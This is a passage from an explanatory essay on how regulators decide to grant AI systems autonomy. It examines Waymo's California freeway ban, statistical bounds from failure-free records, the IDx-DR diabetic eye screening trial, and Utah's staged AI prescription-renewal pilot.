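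Waymo's cars have, however, repeatedly driven into closed lanes, which a careful and competent driver would not do. In November 2026, three of them entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which the highway patrol slows or holds back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already imposed restrictions and required corrections after similar incidents in May. On 11 November, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

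Waymo says that these incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so none of them counts against the 82%. The number of injury crashes is a partial specification, like a test suite, and it misses dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused an injury. California's regulators recognized the danger without a formal rule about cones, and they acted without waiting for a car to hit a construction worker.

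The ban removed autonomy only on freeways, where the evidence no longer supported it. It applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for testing and one for carrying the public (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides elsewhere too; five areas had offered them, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was the second such halt of the year in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars kept running on city streets. Waymo continued to test on freeways with trained specialists (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026), so freeway driving went back from full to partial autonomy. California will lift the restriction once Waymo shows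 that its corrections work.

### What a record without failures shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is good evidence against any failure rate that would have made such a record unlikely. Taking 5% as the limit, the highest rate that remains plausible is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

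So after 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect society to demand a rate a thousand times lower than people's. On their rougher figures, that takes about 30 billion miles, and three times as many for 95% confidence.

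Waymo's 270 million miles are close to the 275 million required if no deaths count, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Counting that death against the Waymo is harsh, but leaving it out requires a judgment about fault. If two deaths count, the required distance rises to about 580 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for cars that drive mostly on city streets, because it includes deaths on fast rural roads.

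Injury crashes are common enough to give a much firmer answer. Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180. Chance alone could easily move the 180 up or down by about 26, so the reduction would be between 79% and 85%. A fleet that avoids injuries so well probably avoids deaths too, but it might have a rare fault that is nearly always fatal, which a count of ordinary injuries would hardly reveal.

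New conditions weaken the inference for a similar reason. If one mile in 10,000 passes an active lane closure, 270 million miles include only 27,000 miles of closures. Even with no failures in those 27,000 miles, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one per 9,000 miles. A fleet that expands to a snowy city or to freeways starts with almost no record of driving in those conditions.

Software changes cause a further difficulty because part of the record comes from versions no longer on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing even one line of code means starting the record again. This is too strict, since a small repair to the parking code is unlikely to affect how a car behaves at 60 miles an hour. But nobody can know how much of the old record still applies without understanding the change, which is hard when a neural network makes most of the decisions. Engineers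 can test the new version over billions of simulated miles, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator can be accurate for one version and wrong for the next. If the new version occasionally confuses human drivers by doing something odd, the simulator may have no data on how they react.

A proof handles rare events and changed software better than a driving record does. The RSS theorem covers a lorry that brakes hard once in a billion miles just as well as one that does so every day, provided it brakes no harder than B. When the software changes, a machine can check a revised proof without any new driving. But the proof covers only what is in the model, whereas a driving record includes everything the cars met, such as cones and police officers, even if no engineer had thought of it. Developers can use cars on the road to test the theorem's assumption by measuring how often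 the vehicle in front brakes harder than B.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Results are easier to measure in medicine than in driving. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI device that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images.

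Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues describe the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 people at ten clinics who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. Staff with a few hours' training took two photographs of each eye, and the device decided whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy. The researchers could compare results for 819 patients.

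For the reference standard, certified photographers took a separate set of images that covered more of the retina and included scans of its layers. Specialists at an independent reading centre graded these images on an established scale of severity. The grades depended on human judgment, but the specialists had more and better images than the device did. Long-term studies had linked the grades to later loss of sight, so researchers didn't have to wait years to see which patients went blind.

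The device found 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). The researchers had set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity in advance. Only 198 patients had the disease, so the sensitivity is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%.

The effect of these rates on patients depends on how common the disease is. If 100 out of 1,000 patients have it, the device refers about 87 of them, along with 84 who don't have it, and clears the other 829. About 13 of those 829, or 1.5%, have the disease and go home without knowing it. No clinician looks at the photographs of the patients it clears, so the device has full autonomy in those cases.

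A trial of 819 people could justify letting the device screen for diabetic eye damage without review, while autonomous driving requires evidence from hundreds of millions of miles, because the acceptable error rate is much higher for screening. A missed case rarely leads to blindness within months, and the patient should return for another screening in a year. The device may well miss the same faint damage twice, but many people with diabetes would otherwise have had no eye examination.

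An eye specialist examines the patients the device refers and decides on treatment, and patients whose photographs are too poor to use need another examination. The device tests for only this disease, so a patient with a negative result could still have glaucoma. The authorized version did not learn from new patients, so the clinics used the same software that the researchers had tested.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

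A correct prescription renewal is harder to define, because the decision depends on the patient's whole condition. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but that Utah waived those requirements and the FDA signalled no plan to intervene.

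The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits Doctronic's system to renewing 192 drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days, when a clinician has already prescribed them. The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Patients verify their identity and photograph the label. The system then checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

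The agreement removes human review in three stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The system gains full autonomy at the second stage. By the 3/n rule, if 250 patients had no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 1.2%, and with 1,250 patients it would be 0.24%. At 100,000 renewals a year, 0.24% would still mean up to 240 serious errors. A physician quoted by Fortune (2026) also objected that a small error rate can do real harm at scale. Monthly samples would catch only some of these errors. If ten renewals in a month were seriously wrong, a 5% sample would include at least one of them about 40% of the time, and by then the patients might have taken the drugs.

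TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

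Without review, the system would have renewed about a quarter of the requests that needed a doctor's attention, which makes the 91% less impressive. Out of every 100 requests, about 26 needed that attention. The system correctly referred about 19 of them and recommended renewing about 6.5 that the doctor was not ready to approve.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure. Either the first doctor or a second one approved 97% of the recommended renewals. By that count, the system would have wrongly renewed about a tenth of the requests that needed attention. But the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they might not have noticed if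 it had failed to ask about a symptom.

Utah's own updates on safety are fairly encouraging. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, although an outside team had found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other, and the state had removed one drug and started an independent evaluation.

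Doctors' organizations think the state is treating a medical decision as paperwork. Representatives of the American College of Physicians argued in a letter that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the fact, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a doctor was still approving every renewal.

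That was still true seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare. The pilot therefore shows only how a state might decide whether to grant full autonomy, and not yet that full autonomy succeeds. It is also unclear how many cases will be reviewed in the second stage. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it would check 10% of them, but the agreement requires doctors to review them all.

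### Conditions behind the permissions

The three permissions cover very different work, but the regulators relied on similar protections:

| | Waymo in California | Retinal screening | Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Driving in approved areas and conditions | One disease, in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of it | Listed drugs that a clinician has already prescribed |
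| Evidence | Crashes and dangerous incidents | Comparison with specialists' grades | Agreement with doctors |
| Fallback | The car stops safely or asks remote staff for advice | Referral to an eye specialist | Referral to a doctor |
| Liability | The company must show it can pay $5 million in damages | The maker has said it accepts liability for diagnostic errors | Patients can still sue the company |
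| Ending permission | The state can restrict or suspend permits | The FDA can require changes or a recall | The state can end the agreement at any time |

The evidence is useful because its scope is narrow. A record predicts future performance best when the new work resembles the old, and city streets and repeat prescriptions vary less from case to case than the requests people send to a general-purpose assistant. A fallback helps only if the system detects that it needs one. The Waymo cars that entered the closed lanes evidently did not treat the closures as a reason to stop, much as a permit system might approve Fuller's military truck without human review.

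Liability matters because, in the review calculation, a firm that bears only a tenth of the losses drops reviews that are worth their cost. Fortune reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering the AI system. But health law professor Michelle Mello found the contract unclear about the company's responsibility for injured patients, according to TechTarget's summary of her commentary. The state's slides mention later changes to the terms to clarify liability.

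The power to withdraw permission limits the harm from a wrong decision if somebody notices the failures soon enough. California could see cars entering closures on public freeways. In Utah, a patient harmed by a prescription renewal might become ill at home without anybody connecting the illness with the drug. The monthly reports and the complaints line help, but they depend on the company or the patient recognizing what went wrong.

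Good results also create pressure to expand what a system is allowed to do. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. Each such change makes the earlier results less relevant. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, October 2026) reported that Utah had added three more pilots, one of them for first prescriptions of acne treatments. A record of renewals is weak evidence about first prescriptions, because for a renewal a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.
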